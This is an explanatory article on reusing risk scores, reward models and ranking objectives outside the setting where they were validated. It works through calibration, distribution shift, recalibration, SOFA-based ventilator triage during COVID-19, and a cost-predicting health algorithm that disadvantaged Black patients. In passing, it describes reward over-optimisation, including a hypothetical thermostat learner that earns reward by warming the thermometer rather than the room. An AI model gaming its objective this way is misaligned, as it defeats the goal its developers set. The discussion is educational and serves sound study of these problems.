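# Reusing objective functions outside the domain where they were validated

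## What objective functions are and what it means to validate one

An objective function is the quantity that a computer system predicts, ranks by, minimises or maximises. A credit model predicts the chance that a borrower will default. A social network ranks posts by an estimate of how strongly a user will react to them. A company that trains a chatbot adjusts it so that its answers get higher scores from a second model. Each number serves a target, which is what the people who use the number want to know or bring about, such as sound lending, a feed worth reading or helpful answers. Developers can rarely write the target itself into a program, so they use a proxy, which is a quantity they can measure.

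Careful developers validate an objective function before anyone relies on it. Validation is evidence that the function does its job for a stated use in a stated population. The intended use is the developer's account of the function's purpose, users and setting. But a finished function is easy to copy, and people regularly use one for a job it wasn't validated for. This is called off-label use, a term from medicine, where doctors prescribe a drug off-label when they prescribe it for a purpose outside its approved ones. Off-label use of an objective function can work well, but nobody knows whether it does until someone either shows that the old evidence still applies or gathers new evidence, which is called revalidation. Either way, they need the function's provenance, which is the record of its data, labels, authors, versions and earlier uses.

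### Four kinds of objective

The simplest kind of objective function is the risk score, a number that ranks people or cases by their predicted chance of an outcome. For example, QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years, and a doctor can offer treatment to everyone who scores above a cut-off.

A reward model is a trained model that scores the outputs of another AI system, the policy model. Developers use the scores to choose among finished outputs, or to train the policy model towards outputs that score better. The raw material is usually a large set of comparisons: an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, explains how comparisons become scores. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that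 an annotator prefers answer *i* to answer *j*:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores. With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the annotator picks the first answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

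The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself. Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so a developer could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted choice. The comparisons therefore don't support a rule such as "publish any answer that scores above 3", even though such a rule looks natural to someone who picks up the model later.

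Bradley and Terry's formula was used early on to rank sports teams. According to Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, it describes annotators only if every answer has one fixed underlying value and annotators depart from that value through personal biases whose differences follow a particular statistical curve. The data are also much sparser than in sport. A public leaderboard of 130 chatbots drew on more than 1.7 million comparisons, while each answer in a typical reward-model dataset appears in just one comparison, so the model has to infer most scores from features of the text. The fixed-value assumption also hides a choice about whose preferences to measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling the choices of annotators who disagree produces a single score that depends on whom the developers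 sampled and how they fitted the model, rather than a neutral "human preference".

A feed-ranking objective is a weighted sum of predicted actions. Suppose a platform predicts the chance that a user will like a post, reply to it or hide it, and gives these actions weights of 1, 10 and −50. A post with chances of 20%, 1% and 0.1% scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25. A post with chances of 5%, 4% and 0.2% scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.35 and ranks higher. If the weight on replies is halved, the first post scores 0.20 and the second 0.15, so their order reverses. Engineers can check the predicted chances against what users do, but accurate predictions don't validate the weights, which express what the platform's managers have decided to value.

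An optimiser is a procedure that maximises whatever number its designers give it. Lambert's example is a thermostat that learns by trial and error. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many attempts it learns to heat the room when it is cold. Comfort is not part of the procedure, so with a reward for 90°F, the same learner would overheat the room just as reliably. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for outputs that score highly. A doctor who reads a risk score applies almost none, while a training run that tries millions of outputs applies a great deal.

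### What the usual tests measure

Researchers validate risk scores mainly with two statistics, AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

Take ten people and a score for heart attacks. Five of them get a predicted risk of 60%, and three of those five have a heart attack. The other five get 20%, and one of them has a heart attack. The base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the population, is four in ten. Predictions match frequencies exactly, so the score is perfectly calibrated. To get the AUROC, pair each of the four people who had a heart attack with each of the six who did not, which makes 24 pairs. The person with the heart attack has the higher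 score in 12 pairs and the lower score in 2. The remaining 10 are ties, which count half. That comes to 17 out of 24, or 0.71. Now keep the people and change the predictions:

| Predictions for the two groups of five | Heart attacks predicted | Heart attacks observed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 4 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 6% and 2% (every risk divided by ten) | 0.4 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 40% for everyone | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

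Dividing all of a model's accurate risk predictions by ten preserves the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same. But a doctor who trusted a resulting prediction of 6% would send home patients whose real risk is 60%. Predicting the base rate for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding whom to treat because every patient gets the same number.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point with ADNEX, a working model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It had an AUROC of 0.91 among 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but the model would then steer even women at extreme risk away from advanced surgery.

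Such gaps also occur in practice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a validation of two cardiovascular scores on two million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so anyone choosing by AUROC alone would pick NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% cut-off, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, appraisals of machine-learning prediction models across medicine keep finding that calibration is the measure studies most often omit.

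The standard test for reward models resembles AUROC, since it measures whether the model ranks the better answer first. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) argue that existing benchmarks assume one universal preference, and they built 1,097 test cases in which the right answer depends on what a particular user wants. The best of 24 leading reward models ranked the right answer first 49.27% of the time. This result means that a high score on a benchmark that assumes one preference is weak evidence of how a model will perform for users with other preferences. It does not mean that reward models fail half the time in ordinary use, because the test cases concentrate on differences in taste.

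A good AUROC and good calibration do not show that a score should be used to make decisions. For ADNEX, a common cut-off for advanced surgery is a 10% chance of malignancy, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer. Clinicians from different countries proposed cut-offs anywhere from 5% to 40%. Neither statistic can settle that disagreement, because it is about how harmful an unnecessary advanced operation is compared with a missed cancer. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that good statistics do not justify concluding that "our model can be used to aid decisions about ovarian surgery".

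### Validity belongs to a use

People who design educational and psychological tests faced this problem long before people in machine learning did, and they responded by no longer calling tests themselves valid. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Messick (1995) applied validity instead to the meaning of a score and the actions people base on it. He treated it as a permanently open empirical question whether that meaning holds for other groups and settings. He defined "score" broadly as any summary of consistent performance, including measures of objects and institutions as well as people, so the term also covers a reward model's output.

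Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned the idea into a procedure. The evaluator writes out every inference between a test-taker's responses and the proposed use, with its assumptions, and then examines whether each one is plausible. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. Evidence for an interpretation does not validate a use built on it. Kane also points out that rejecting a use does not necessarily overturn the interpretation, since a score can be a sound prediction but a bad basis for a particular decision.

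*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the testing profession's rulebook. Three American bodies publish it jointly: NCME (the National Council on Measurement in Education), AERA (the American Educational Research Association) and the psychologists' national association. The 2014 edition treats the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. Under its rules, test developers must support the uses they recommend. When someone uses a score in a way that nobody has validated, "it is incumbent on the user to justify the new interpretation", with a rationale and, if necessary, new evidence. How much new evidence is needed is a matter of professional judgement and depends on the evidence that already exists.

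An example in the Standards shows why the user has this responsibility. A school district tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The scores may well predict who will cope with kindergarten tasks, and the test's developer has to show that they do. Even then, turning low scorers away may not be good for them, because they might be the ones who gain most from attending. The district has to evaluate that policy because the district chose it.

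No newer edition has appeared. In 2024, AERA announced the committee that is to revise the text (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*), and in 2026 AERA and NCME were still presenting proposed changes to their members and inviting comments. In a survey that Zahner reports, NCME members asked for the revision to deal with AI and machine learning.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015), objects that the unified view uses "validity" for two different questions: what a score means, and whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. Strong evidence that a biology exam measures biology does not show that schools should withhold diplomas from those who fail it, and evidence that the diploma rule keeps pupils in school does not show that the exam measures biology. Cizek would keep "validity" for meaning and use "justification"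 for use. The choice of terms matters little to someone who wants to reuse a score, because both camps hold that evidence about meaning cannot by itself justify a use. If anything, Cizek's separation makes it easier to notice when evidence for the use is missing.

### The portability trap and the case for reuse

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a "portability trap", in which designers fail to see that a solution made for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. The paper attributes this to programmers learning to value code that is as abstract as possible, because others can reuse it and because it looks elegant. Machine learning strengthens the habit by grouping problems by type of task. Predicting reoffending, loan default and poor performance at work are all "binary classification", so a better classifier looks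 like an advance on all three, and standard software libraries make it easy to move from one problem to another.

The field has tools for this problem, called domain adaptation methods, which adjust a model from one dataset for use on another. Selbst and colleagues argue that these methods represent context "merely as shifts in the joint distribution of features and labels". The joint distribution is how often each combination of facts about a case (features) and recorded outcome (label) occurs. Two courts could have the same joint distribution and still differ in what their judges do with a score. If a tool comes with a guarantee of equal treatment at certain thresholds, and judges in one court override it selectively, the guarantee fails there even though the data have not shifted. The argument seems right about what the methods can express, but it does not show how often transplanted systems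 fail, and a careful engineer could add some of the missing context, such as judges' responses, to the model.

No one can do without abstraction. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) build on the 2019 paper but stress that large organisations depend on simplified pictures, which let each worker do a job without knowing everyone else's. In their account, the fault is leaving out a factor that mattered.

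There are also good reasons to reuse an objective function, most obviously cost. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, needed comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for its reward model, by Lambert's account, and few organisations want to collect that many again for each new product. In medicine the obstacle is often a shortage of cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb in the 2019 paper that a precise calibration curve requires at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. For a disease that affects one person in a hundred, that means following about 20,000 people. They write that with small datasets it is reasonable not to develop a model at all. A clinic with too few cases may do better to borrow a model and correct it, starting with the intercept, the constant that moves all predictions up or down together.

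Sharing one score also lets hospitals compare their patients, and Messick counted comparability, along with validity and fairness, among the social values that measurement serves. Existing validation evidence often applies in a new setting too. Personnel psychologists have found that ability tests valid for one job are frequently valid for another.

### Five things that can change

Whether the original validation evidence still applies in a new domain depends on what the reuse changes. Five kinds of change are possible, and a single reuse can involve several.

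- The population changes when a score meets people or cases unlike those in the validation data. Base rates may differ, and so may the links between the predictors and the outcome.
- The target changes when someone reads the number as a measure of something else, for instance when an insurer treats the risk of a heart attack as a measure of general ill health.
- The decision changes when the prediction stays the same but a different action hangs on it, as when American courts took COMPAS, a criminal risk score, from the supervision of offenders into sentencing. The harm done by each kind of error then changes too.
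- The environment changes when a system pursues its objective in new surroundings or on new tasks. The thermostat's reward works in a room where the heater is the only way to move the thermometer. Attach a robot arm to the same learner, and it can earn the same reward by warming the thermometer.
- The role changes when developers stop using a score to judge outputs and start training on the judgement.

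Validation evidence may no longer apply when an objective function's role changes, even if the population, target, decision and environment stay the same. Suppose a reward model picks the better of two answers nine times in ten, when tested on answers that no one had tuned to score well with it. Training then pushes the policy model towards whatever scores highly, including the kinds of answer that the reward model overrates, so the outputs drift away from the sample behind the nine-in-ten figure. Engineers expect some of this over-optimisation. The standard training objective, as Lambert gives it, subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy model moves away from its starting point, and the developer chooses how heavily to weight the penalty against the reward.

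## The same score applied to a different population

A score is validated on one group of people, and the next hospital or bank to use it will have a different group. We can describe the differences using *X* for the features the score uses, such as age or blood pressure, and *Y* for the outcome. Then $P(X)$ is how common each combination of features is, $P(Y)$ is the base rate, $P(Y \mid X)$ is the risk for people with given features, and $P(X \mid Y)$ is the distribution of features among people with or without the outcome. These distributions can shift between groups in any of three ways.

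- The mix of cases changes when $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. A clinic may see more old people, although a 70-year-old there runs the same risk as a 70-year-old anywhere else. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift.
- The base rate changes, in the strict sense, when $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. A winter wave makes flu more common without altering what flu looks like. The technical name is label shift.
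- The relation between features and outcome changes when $P(Y \mid X)$ changes in a way that a new base rate cannot account for. A new drug may rescue patients whose blood results used to mean death. This is concept shift.

A score may need no adjustment when the mix of cases changes. If it gives the right risk for each kind of person, it will still do so when one kind becomes more common, but its AUROC can fall. The heart-attack score from the earlier example correctly gave half the patients a risk of 60% and the other half 20%, and had an AUROC of 0.71. At a clinic where only one patient in ten belongs to the 60% group, every predicted risk is still correct, but the AUROC drops to 0.60 because most patients now share a score. A lower AUROC in a new population therefore doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong.

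Real scores are approximations, and they fit the most common kinds of patient best. If the mix of patients changes, a developer can refit the score on the old data, weighting each case by $P_{new}(X)/P_{old}(X)$. Calculating the weights requires the features $X$ of patients in the new population, but not their outcomes. Weighting can't help with kinds of patient that are absent from the old data.

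Analysts can also correct a score without new outcome data if only the base rate has changed. They need new outcome data if the relation between the predictors and the outcome has changed, because the old data no longer describe it.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose a score is well calibrated where 20% of people have the outcome, and it gives someone a risk of 40%. In a population with a base rate of 5%, that figure is too high. The correction works on odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With $p$ for the old prediction, $\pi$ for the old base rate and primes for the new values:

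$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.40}{0.60} \times \frac{0.05/0.95}{0.20/0.80} \approx 0.14$$

Odds of 0.14 are a risk of about 12%.

The formula is Bayes's rule applied twice. A person's odds equal the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that person's features are among people with the outcome than among people without it. Here the ratio is 0.667/0.25, or 2.67. The correction keeps this ratio and replaces the original base-rate odds with those of the new population. Base rates differ this widely in practice. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* reports tests of one intensive-care score in ten groups of patients whose mortality in intensive care ranged from 4.0% to 20.5%.

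The new base rate can be estimated without outcome data. If a score flags 80% of people who have the outcome and 10% of people who don't, and it flags 13.5% of the new population, the base rate there must be 5%, since 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.135.

All of this assumes that $P(X \mid Y)$ has stayed the same, and often it hasn't. Suppose half of a hospital's patients smoke, and smokers have a 40% risk while non-smokers have none. The base rate is 20%. At a second hospital, one patient in eight smokes, so the base rate is 5%, but a smoker's risk is still 40%. The correction would wrongly lower that estimate to 12%, because it adjusts for a drop in the base rate that comes entirely from there being fewer smokers, and the score already accounts for smoking.

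Data on features alone can't always show which shift has happened. For example, the score with the 60% and 20% groups might be used at a clinic where 40% of patients fall in the high group instead of half. If the mix of cases changed, a patient in that group still has a 60% risk, and 36% of all the clinic's patients will have the outcome. If the base rate changed in the strict sense, the same patient's risk is 30% and the overall figure is 16%. Both explanations fit the clinic's feature data equally well, so telling them apart requires waiting for outcomes or knowing something about causes. As a rough guide, the base-rate correction is suitable when the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms, and misleading when the features produce the outcome, as smoking causes disease.

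### Recalibrating with local outcomes

A hospital that has recorded some outcomes of its own can correct a borrowed score without guessing at the type of shift. The usual method fits two numbers:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $a$ is the intercept and $b$ the slope, and the score is unchanged when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Changing only the intercept multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. The base-rate correction above does this with $a = \ln 0.21$, or −1.56. A slope below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle: with $b = 0.5$, a 90% risk becomes 75% and a 10% risk becomes 25%. A slope above 1 spreads the predictions out. Scores that fitted chance patterns in their original data typically need a slope below 1.

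*Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* reports intercepts for SOFA-2, an intensive-care score. The AUROC was 0.77 for both men and women. But the intercept was −0.09 for men and 0.12 for women, so men's odds of dying were about 9% lower than predicted and women's about 13% higher. For patients whose race or ethnicity was unknown, the intercept was 0.65, so their odds of dying were nearly double the prediction.

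Recalibration needs little data because it estimates only two numbers, an intercept and a slope. But any positive slope leaves patients in the same order, so a score that ranks them badly will still do so after recalibration.

### When a finding can travel

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, offer a general method for deciding whether a result from one population holds in another. They mainly consider causal results, such as the effect of a treatment. The analyst draws a selection diagram, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Square nodes, labelled *S*, point at every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. The omitted squares matter most, because by leaving one out the analyst asserts that a variable responds to its causes in the same way in both populations. The analyst usually has to defend that claim with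 knowledge of the subject rather than with the data.

Their simplest case is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where the ages differ. The only square points at age, *z*, and the transport formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The star marks New York, and $do(x)$ means that the researchers assigned the treatment instead of watching who took it. The formula averages the trial's results for each age group, weighted by New York's age distribution. If 90% of treated patients under 65 survive and 60% of older ones do, survival among treated patients should be 84% in a city where one patient in five is older and 75% in a city where half are.

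A different diagram gives a different formula for the same numbers. Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and the two cities differ in those skills only because New Yorkers learn languages earlier. Language skills have no effect on survival, so the trial's result carries over unchanged. Reweighting by language skills would introduce an error, because in the trial they are partly a sign of age.

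Sometimes no formula exists. If a square points at survival itself, people of the same age may respond differently to the treatment in New York for reasons nobody measured. The Los Angeles trial and New York's age records would then fit either outcome, the treatment working in New York or failing there, so no calculation on those data can show which is true. Records of who took the treatment in New York and who survived would show it only if no unmeasured factor affected both treatment and survival. Bareinboim and Pearl also proved that their procedure is complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists.

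The same diagrams can represent all three shifts. A square pointing only at features that cause the outcome represents a change in the mix of cases. A square pointing at an outcome that causes the features represents a change in the base rate. A square pointing at an outcome that the features cause represents a change in the relation between features and outcome, which is likely when a score built on familiar illnesses is applied to a new disease.

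### SOFA and the rationing of ventilators

That happened in 2020 with SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. The score gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), based on the worst readings of the past day, and adds them up. A European working group developed it in 1994 for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024) quotes the warning from the score's creators that it was "designed not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications". *The SOFA score*, a 2019 review, points out that the creators accepted that any such measure must be associated with mortality, and a later study in 16 countries found the association. So there was some basis for using SOFA as a predictor,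 at least in ordinary intensive care.

When COVID-19 threatened to exhaust the supply of ventilators, American hospitals wrote rules for rationing them. *Ventilator Triage Policies During the COVID-19 Pandemic at U.S. Hospitals* (2020) is a survey of hospitals linked to bioethics programmes. Of the 91 programme directors contacted in March 2020, 67 replied. According to NEJM Journal Watch, half the hospitals had no finished policy and seven more could not share theirs, which left 26 policies to analyse. Sherak and colleagues report that 20 of the 26 used SOFA. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes three widely imitated schemes. Pennsylvania's gave top priority to patients scoring below 6, New York's to those below 8 and Maryland's to those below 9. In a severe shortage, only patients in the top tier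 would get intensive care.

Sherak and colleagues tested SOFA on adults with COVID-19 admitted to five hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between March and August 2020. They fitted one model that predicted death in hospital from the highest SOFA score of the first 24 hours and another that predicted it from age alone. They then did the same with intensive-care patients from 2014 and 2015.

| Patients | Number | AUROC of SOFA | AUROC of age |
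|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, all admissions | 2,648 | 0.679 | 0.795 |
| COVID-19, intensive care only | 642 | 0.562 | 0.698 |
| Earlier intensive care | 75,601 | 0.735 | 0.628 |

Age alone was a better predictor for COVID-19 patients than SOFA, which scores six organ systems, while the reverse was true for the earlier patients. SOFA was designed for intensive care, and most of the Yale patients were never admitted there, so the second row shows only those who were. Age was still the better predictor among them, although the estimates are rough with 642 patients.

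The mix of cases had changed, and so had the risk of death at a given SOFA score. The Yale patients had a median score of 1, and 17.1% of them died. The earlier patients had a median of 8, and 10.8% died. If a given score had meant the same risk in both groups, the group with the lower scores should have had fewer deaths. The gap between the medians depends partly on how researchers compute the score. Miller and colleagues got a median of 4 from the same database of earlier patients, which is still well above 1.

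The reason the relation changed is less clear. Sherak and colleagues found the same spread of scores in both groups. This counts against the popular explanation, which was that COVID-19 patients' scores would bunch together because the disease mostly attacks the lungs, and the lungs supply only one of SOFA's six parts. They suspect that the unusually strong link between age and death in COVID-19 explains part of the result. They had no separate scores for each organ, so they couldn't test whether other organs failed later.

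Many guidelines treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive. In the Yale data, 33% of patients at or above that cut-off died. Survival fell below half only among those who scored 12 or more. Even if a one-in-three risk of death could justify withholding a ventilator, the people who chose the cut-off had believed the risk was much higher.

The score did even worse when doctors would actually have used it. Raschke, Rangan and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)*, studied patients about to go on a ventilator in 18 intensive-care units in the American Southwest. SOFA had an AUROC of 0.59, the same figure that Raschke's group had found in an earlier study of 675 patients. The AUROC was low partly because patients who all need a ventilator resemble one another more than patients in general do. SOFA was also badly calibrated.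 Its median predicted risk of death was 18%, but about 65% of the patients died. Multiplying everyone's predicted odds of death by about eight and a half would close most of that gap, but it would leave the AUROC at 0.59. The C-TIME paper also says SOFA was originally designed to predict death in sepsis, which SOFA's creators had expressly denied.

In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) fitted SOFA to deaths at 12 hospitals in the Chicago area and applied it to 10 around St. Louis, using samples in which 90% of patients had COVID-19. Mortality was 23% in the first group and 14% in the second, so they recalibrated the model to match the St. Louis average. The average prediction was then right, but the model predicted 13% mortality for patients under 40, of whom 5% died, and 14% for patients over 80, of whom 31% died. Rationing by these predictions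 would have turned away young patients with excellent chances of survival. Adding age to the model fixed the calibration across age groups and raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.62, which is still poor.

Many states had taken age out of their protocols after a federal civil-rights office issued non-binding guidance in 2020. Hermsen and colleagues think states left age out for fear of the law, and they argue that the law allows protocols to use age as a predictor of survival.

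None of the 22 hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied ran out of ventilators or activated its rationing plan. The errors are ones the plans would have made if activated, so none of this shows that anyone was denied a ventilator because of SOFA.

### Studies in which SOFA did well

Several teams reached the opposite conclusion. Fayed, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction*, report an AUROC of 0.883 among 320 COVID-19 patients with severe breathing trouble at one Detroit hospital. All 81 patients who scored 0 or 1 survived, and all seven who scored 12 or more died. *Predictive Value of SOFA and qSOFA for In-Hospital Mortality in COVID-19 Patients* reports 0.800 for 133 patients in Timisoara, Romania. *The prognostic value of the SOFA score in patients with COVID-19* reports 0.995, a nearly perfect result that is hard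 to take at face value from a study of 117 patients. The largest favourable study covered 20,045 hospitalisations in Miami, 1,894 of them with COVID-19. The University of Miami Miller School's *Miller School Study Evaluates Predictive Value of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score* describes the score as highly accurate with and without the disease, though not perfect. This is the university's own account of a score in its rationing policy, but the study is too large to dismiss.

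Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. Fayed and colleagues used the worst readings within 48 hours of the onset of severe breathing trouble, so their scores could include the decline of patients who were already dying. A triage officer has to decide before seeing that decline. Among 425 intensive-care patients in Bucharest, SOFA's AUROC was 0.699 at admission and 0.788 two days later (Moisa, Corneci and colleagues, 2022, *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model*). The patients also differ. A sample that ranges from mildly to critically ill is easier to rank than one in which everyone is about to need a ventilator.

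Even in Detroit, the old risk figures needed correcting. Patients who scored 4 or 5 died about as often as the original SOFA studies would suggest (20.9% against 20.2%), but mortality was 50% rather than the predicted 33.3% at scores of 8 or 9, and 82.3% rather than 50% at 10 or 11. Mortality rose with the score, as predicted, but the predicted risks rose too slowly, which a slope above 1 corrects. The numbers are small, and only 17 patients scored 10 or 11.

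Moisa and colleagues built a replacement from SOFA, age and a blood-cell ratio, and it reached 0.796 at admission. In their formula, one SOFA point carries the same weight as about 4.3 years of age. Hermsen and colleagues, using American patients and a different method, found about 3.8 years. This agreement is some evidence that age was most of what SOFA lacked in COVID-19, although the Moisa paper reports no test of its formula on patients from outside Bucharest.

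### Mixed evidence on race

The same score can also mean different things for different groups within one population. Miller and colleagues examined 95,549 Black and white patients treated in intensive care before the pandemic. At equal scores, Black patients died less often than white patients. In Pennsylvania's top tier, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients. The kidney part of the score is a likely cause, because it relies on creatinine, a waste product that averages higher in Black patients than in white patients with equal kidney function.

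Miller and colleagues calculated that, in a severe shortage, Pennsylvania's rules would have wrongly put Black patients below the top tier in up to 15.6% of their admissions. Raising the cut-off for Black patients by two points made the odds of death in the top tier equal, so the calculation counted every admission in which a Black patient scored 6 or 7. This makes the figure less precise than it looks. The direction of the bias is better supported than its size. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* similarly found that SOFA ranked most ethnic groups about equally well but overpredicted deaths, particularly among African American patients. It drew partly on the same database as Miller's team, so the two results are not independent.

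Miller and colleagues didn't know whether the bias would persist in COVID-19, and later studies disagree. At Yale, Sherak and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white COVID-19 patients, either in how well SOFA ranked them or in mortality at scores of 3 and above. They also cite an earlier analysis in which Black patients there had 1.5 times the odds of scoring 6 or more, so a cut-off would have excluded more of them even if the score was equally accurate. In St. Louis, Hermsen and colleagues found that SOFA overpredicted mortality for Black patients (13.6% predicted, 12.0% observed) and underpredicted it for white patients (13.7% predicted, 14.5% observed). Adding age lowered the prediction for Black patients only slightly, to 13.4%. The Yale study had 673 Black patients and could easily have missed a gap the size of the one in St. Louis, so a modest bias against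 Black patients seems more likely than none.

### The score since the pandemic

In 2025 researchers published SOFA-2, which accounts for modern treatments. According to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, SOFA-2 raised the AUROC for mortality from 0.77 to 0.79 across several large intensive-care databases. This small gain came in the kind of population where the old score already worked, so it is little evidence of how SOFA-2 would perform in the next new disease. Fayed and colleagues note that patients in the 2009 flu pandemic survived more often than SOFA predicted, whereas COVID-19 patients died more often than expected, so a hospital could not apply one fixed correction in advance.

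Rationing plans still predict short-term survival "almost ubiquitously" with SOFA, according to Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Simulating crisis triage*. Their simulation applies eight ways of allocating ventilators, including a lottery and first come, first served, to the records of 2,365 patients from New York's first COVID-19 wave. They have not yet published which one saves the most lives.

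## A score that predicts one thing used as a measure of another

Reweighting and recalibration improve a score's predictions of the outcome it was built to predict, but they don't help someone who wants to know something else. A hospital may want to know which patients are ill but have a score that predicts whose care will be expensive. A platform may want to show people posts they value but have a score that predicts what they will click on. Either score can predict its outcome perfectly in the population where its developers validated it and still be misleading about what the hospital or platform wants to know.

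### A model of cost and need

Suppose the cost that a hospital records for a patient depends on how much care the patient needs and how much of it the patient manages to get:

$$C = N \times A$$

Here $C$ is the recorded cost for the year, $N$ is what it would cost to treat everything wrong with the patient, and $A$ is access, the share of needed care the patient receives. Suppose two groups of five patients have identical needs. The well-served group gets all the care it needs ($A = 1$), while the underserved group gets half ($A = 0.5$), perhaps because its members can't take time off work.

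| Need | Cost in the well-served group | Cost in the underserved group |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $8,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the hospital now has a score that predicts every patient's cost without error. It has four places in a programme for its sickest patients, which it offers to the four with the highest predicted costs. Three places go to well-served patients and one to an underserved patient. The underserved patient with a need of $8,000 is not offered a place because her predicted cost is only $4,000, while a well-served patient with a need of $6,000 is. Ranking by need would have given each group two places.

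Since $N = C/A$, underserved patients are twice as ill as well-served patients with the same score. The usual tests wouldn't reveal this, because they compare predictions with recorded costs, and those match perfectly in both groups. More data or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because the predictions already have no error. Checking how well cost tracks need could also be falsely reassuring, because the correlation between them across the ten patients is 0.79.

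If everyone's access were 0.5, costs would understate everyone's needs by half, but the ranking would still be correct. The ranking can be wrong when access differs between patients.

### The care-management algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this pattern in a commercial algorithm. American health systems use it to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers can rarely examine these tools, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective function. The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year.

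The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers tested calibration by race, meaning whether Black and White patients with the same score went on to have the same outcome. They ran the test once with cost as the outcome and once with health.

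| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score passes the test for cost but not for health. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. On clinical measurements, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score.

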